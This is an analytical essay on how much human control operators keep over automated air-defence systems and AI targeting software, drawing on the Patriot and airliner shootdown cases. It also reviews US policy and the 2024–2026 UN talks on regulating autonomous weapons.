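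The two shootdowns made up 18% of Patriot's 11 engagements in the invasion, a rate that the US Army called unacceptable. The rate is very uncertain because there were so few engagements, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 52% if we treat the engagements as independent. Tighter classification criteria would have reduced the risk to friendly aircraft but made the system more likely to miss a real missile that flew a little slower than expected or came from an unusual angle.

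### Has the operator's role shrunk?

Bode and Watts use the Patriot cases in a broader argument that successive upgrades since the 1970s have moved air-defence operators from controlling weapons to supervising them. Together, the upgrades left operators with a role that is both minimal and "impossibly complex", though no single one removed their control. States kept using the systems and mostly attributed accidents to human error, so the reduced role became accepted as normal without public debate. A future treaty that requires meaningful human control could end up endorsing that role.

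To support this, they catalogued the automated features of 28 air-defence systems, which at least 60 states have used. They worked from manufacturers' brochures, government publications, think-tank reports and the press. Where they could, they recorded how quickly each system responds in automatic mode and how many targets it can track and engage. They also studied accidents involving four systems: the Patriot and the three that shot down airliners.

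| Aircraft | What the crew apparently took it for | Time to decide | Operating mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | Iranian fighter | About 4 minutes | People decided to fire |
| Tornado, 2003 | Anti-radiation missile | About 1 minute | The crew launched the missile |
| Malaysia Airlines 17, 2014 | Ukrainian military transport | Not known | Not known |
| Ukraine International 752, 2020 | Cruise missile | About 10 seconds | Not known, perhaps manual |

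The airliner cases give the argument only mixed support. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes, equipped with the automated Aegis combat system, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The cruiser's crew told their captain that the aircraft was descending towards them, although their own displays showed it climbing. The nearby frigate USS Sides had no Aegis system but received the same radar data, and its captain decided that the aircraft was not behaving like a fighter.

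Automation added to the confusion aboard the Vincennes. Aegis had changed the airliner's track number without the captain's knowledge, and the old number now belonged to a Navy aircraft landing on a carrier. This fits Bode and Watts's point that a complex system is hard to follow in combat. But the Vincennes is their earliest case, so its crew's poor performance in 1988 is weak evidence that crews' control declined afterwards.

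The crew that shot down Malaysia Airlines 17 over eastern Ukraine, killing 298 people, was using a Buk launch vehicle without the command and radar vehicles that normally support it. The crew probably had no access to civilian air traffic data. Nothing suggests that decades of software upgrades caused these serious deficiencies.

The Iranian case may count against the argument. A Tor missile crew shot down Ukraine International 752, killing 176 people. An Iranian commander said the crew, on high alert for an American attack, mistook the airliner for a cruise missile. The operator tried to get permission to fire but could not get through. Bode and Watts infer that the system was probably in manual mode, because an airliner flies so differently from a cruise missile that the software would not have confused them. If so, a person made a mistake that the automatic mode might have avoided.

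The history of the Patriot fits the argument much better. Official figures greatly exaggerated the system's success in the 1991 Gulf War, and afterwards the Army grew confident enough in the automatic mode to cut its crews' training and experience. The officer who decided to fire on the Tornado was a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training. After the shootdowns the Army changed direction, and crews had to get specific authorisation from the Air Force before they fired. Critics complained that this "took Patriot out of the fight", because a ballistic missile leaves no time to ask. A change in practice can therefore give authority back to people as well as take it away, although here it went to a different headquarters and not to the crew.

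The catalogue also has weaknesses. Bode and Watts note that many short-range systems can fire about six seconds after detecting a target, and ask how anybody could deliberate in that time. But six seconds is the system's fastest response, and if it waits for approval, a system that needs six seconds leaves its operator more time than one that needs thirty. They also acknowledge that a system may have an automatic mode that its crews seldom use. Testing their claim would require records of what crews did over several decades, including cases where they correctly held fire. The study includes the captain of the Sides, who held fire, only because another ship fired.

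Their claim about acceptance is stronger. Even the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots suggested in 2020 that two automated systems, Israel's Iron Dome and the American Phalanx, seemed to "function within the bounds of meaningful human control" because they operate within tight limits, target munitions rather than people, and let a person override them. If the leading campaign against autonomous weapons accepts a few seconds of supervision, the practice has arguably become normal. It may also be reasonable, since automation may be the only defence against a very fast missile.

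### Control before the final click

Human control over a weapon may lie mainly in decisions made before the last few seconds. Merel Ekelhof, a researcher in military law, argued in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019) that armed forces exercise control through a long process. Commanders set objectives, analysts study possible targets, lawyers advise, and planners choose the weapon and the time, all before anyone releases it. Bode and Watts cite her work when they say that control involves several people at different stages, but they consider what happens at the moment of use decisive.

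Suppose a pilot bombs a bunker through cloud at night. She didn't choose the target, can't see it, and releases the bomb at the point shown on her display. If we judge only by the release, she controls very little. Yet other people may have spent days confirming what the bunker is for, estimating how many civilians live nearby and choosing a bomb that will spare them. Another pilot picks out a lorry by eye and attacks it after ten seconds' thought. He has more personal control than she does, but I doubt many people would prefer his strike.

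The Tornado inquiry largely supports Ekelhof, because most of the factors it listed concern planning, rules, training and equipment. Reaper crews also fit her description, because they gained influence over strikes but not the authority to order them.

But control exercised in advance depends on facts that can change. A bunker chosen as a target will probably still be there when the bomb arrives, but planners could not assess a radar contact that appeared a minute ago, because none of them knew that this Tornado's IFF would fail. They could have given the crew better criteria and a working data link, but only someone on duty that night could have identified the contact.

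Spreading control among many people also makes it easier for each to assume that somebody else has checked. The final click is therefore a poor measure of how much human control went into an attack, though it better indicates whether anybody can still catch a mistake, provided the person who clicks has the information and time to do so.

### Software that recommends targets

AI can now do some of the analysts' work in the earlier stages. The use of AI in targeting decisions seems to be increasing, according to the policy brief *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*. Some loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find something to attack, also use AI to recognise targets. People usually approve these attacks, but the weapons appear able to attack without approval.

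The US military has said more than most militaries about what its software does. Its Maven system searches drone and satellite images for possible targets. In February 2024, an official at US Central Command told Bloomberg that such software had helped to narrow down targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria, and that people checked its suggestions. The same article reported that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. These figures come from the Army and are for an earlier version of the software. They also cover only tanks, and it is much easier to check whether something is a tank than whether a man is a fighter. They do not include how many wrong suggestions reviewers missed.

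The best-known figures on review times come from contested testimony. In April 2024, the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine published interviews with six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers about a system called Lavender. They said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war in Gaza. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was a man. According to the officers, the army had checked a sample and knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

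The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its rules require analysts to verify independently that each target is lawful.

The officers' statements and the military's policy can both be accurate, because a rule requiring independent verification does not show how long anyone spends on it. The officers describe practices that reflect badly on themselves, which makes their accounts more credible. But the officers are few and anonymous, and the public cannot inspect the records that would confirm or refute what they say.

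The officers' figures would explain the pressure for short reviews. At 20 seconds each, one person could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. At half an hour each, the same list would take 18,500 hours, or roughly nine people working for a year. If 10% of the names were wrong, 3,700 people would be on the list by mistake, and a check that the target was male would catch only the women among them. We cannot work out from these figures how many people died because of such errors, since the officers did not say how many of the 37,000 the army attacked.

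In 2025, an Israeli intelligence officer told the Associated Press about a spreadsheet of students sitting exams that was the only incriminating item in some people's files. A reviewer who did not read Arabic could have mistaken it for something else. This is one anonymous officer's account, but it illustrates why reviewers need a way to check the evidence itself, since more time with the untranslated spreadsheet would not have helped.

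*Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) reports that armed forces are adding autonomous functions to more of their systems, but that public information often does not show how far people were involved in a particular attack.

### The American standard

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires designs that allow commanders and operators "to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". United States policy does not use the phrase "meaningful human control".

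American officials have given two main reasons for this wording. The first is that no single level of involvement suits every weapon and situation, so what is appropriate for a ship under missile attack may be unacceptable in a city. The second is that judgement is different from manual control. A commander who decides where, when and why to switch on a defensive system has exercised judgement, even if the system then picks out the incoming missiles. This is close to Ekelhof's view.

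The directive requires realistic testing of weapons, training for operators, and displays they can readily understand. Senior officials must also review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks are exempt from this review, and they seem to include the Patriot in automatic mode. The exemption makes sense for weapons that have to react in seconds, but it also lets officials skip the review for a type of weapon that has already killed friendly crews.

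The main weakness of the American standard is the word "appropriate", because the Pentagon decides both what is appropriate and whether it has been achieved. An outsider could at least tell whether a crew met a rule that required 30 seconds and a second source of information, though such a rule would be too strict for some weapons and too lax for others. The word "meaningful" has the same problem until somebody attaches conditions to it.

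### The campaign for binding rules

The main alternative to the American approach is a treaty that would ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban weapons that have unpredictable effects or directly target people, and to limit others. The Stop Killer Robots campaign likewise wants to ban weapons that target people or that people cannot meaningfully control. The Patriot targets aircraft and missiles, so a ban on targeting people would presumably not cover it, even though aircraft usually carry people. Whether such a treaty would have changed the outcome for the Tornado depends on its restrictions.

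Governments have discussed this for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty covering weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus. A group of experts spent 2024 to 2026 drafting possible elements of an agreement. According to Reaching Critical Will, which monitors the talks for campaigners, some participants complained that the draft had lost earlier wording on predictability, traceability and reliability. One delegation wanted the draft to prohibit any system that allowed neither meaningful human control nor the draft's alternative, "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

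The number of states ready to negotiate from the draft rose from more than 40 when the group met in March 2026 to more than 70 by the end of that week, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation. The group's chair told a United Nations preparatory meeting that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on September 4. The group left open whether the rules should be binding.

#### Reasons for and against

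Supporters of binding rules on autonomous weapons worry about both war and crime. Someone who activates such a weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where, which makes it harder to protect civilians and to hold anybody responsible. The UN human rights office has also warned that weapons that target people could reach armed groups and criminals. Brazil's ambassador complained that technology was moving faster than diplomacy, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

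The United States and Russia have argued in earlier talks that the laws of war already apply to these weapons. Those laws require an attacker to distinguish civilians from fighters and avoid disproportionate harm, whatever the weapon. The United States adds that automation can make attacks more precise, and that a ban written too early might rule out weapons that would spare civilians. Russia has objected that states do not agree on what an autonomous weapon is.

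The point about existing law is correct, but the laws of war do not specify how much a crew must know about a radar contact or how long a reviewer must look at a name. States could write more specific rules without contradicting the general ones. The objection about precision is stronger, because a flat ban on automatic engagement would also ban systems that protect cities from missiles. The two-part proposals partly address this by restricting these systems instead of banning them.

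#### The 2026 review conference

Before the convention's review conference in November 2026, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on a binding agreement. About 100 states supported binding rules, and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Ukraine, which is at war with Russia, supported a new protocol or was at least open to one, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026).

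Diplomats argued through the night over a few words, and the conference ended after 4 a.m. on November 21. Some formal sessions had already been cancelled because of Russia's procedural objections, diplomats told InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026).

The result was a compromise. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the group of experts has two years to develop an international agreement and recommend whether it should be legally binding. The UN's disarmament chief called this a "significant achievement", but acknowledged that the Secretary-General had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. The Red Cross called it a missed opportunity. Both descriptions are fair, because states have moved from discussing elements of an agreement to drafting one, but any of the countries that opposed binding rules in November can block them again in 2028.

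Some observers and former military officials suggest that supporters could instead negotiate outside the convention. In October, 163 states had backed a call in a UN General Assembly committee to negotiate an agreement, so a separate process would probably have many participants. Governments did this to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and Israel joined neither treaty, so a separate agreement on autonomous weapons might also lack the countries whose weapons matter most.

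Words like "meaningful" and "appropriate" don't settle which risks to accept, so whoever writes the rules will have to choose. A rule that barred a battery from firing in self-defence until it had a data link to its headquarters might have saved the Tornado's crew, but it would also have left the Patriot crew defenceless if the missile on their screen had been real.
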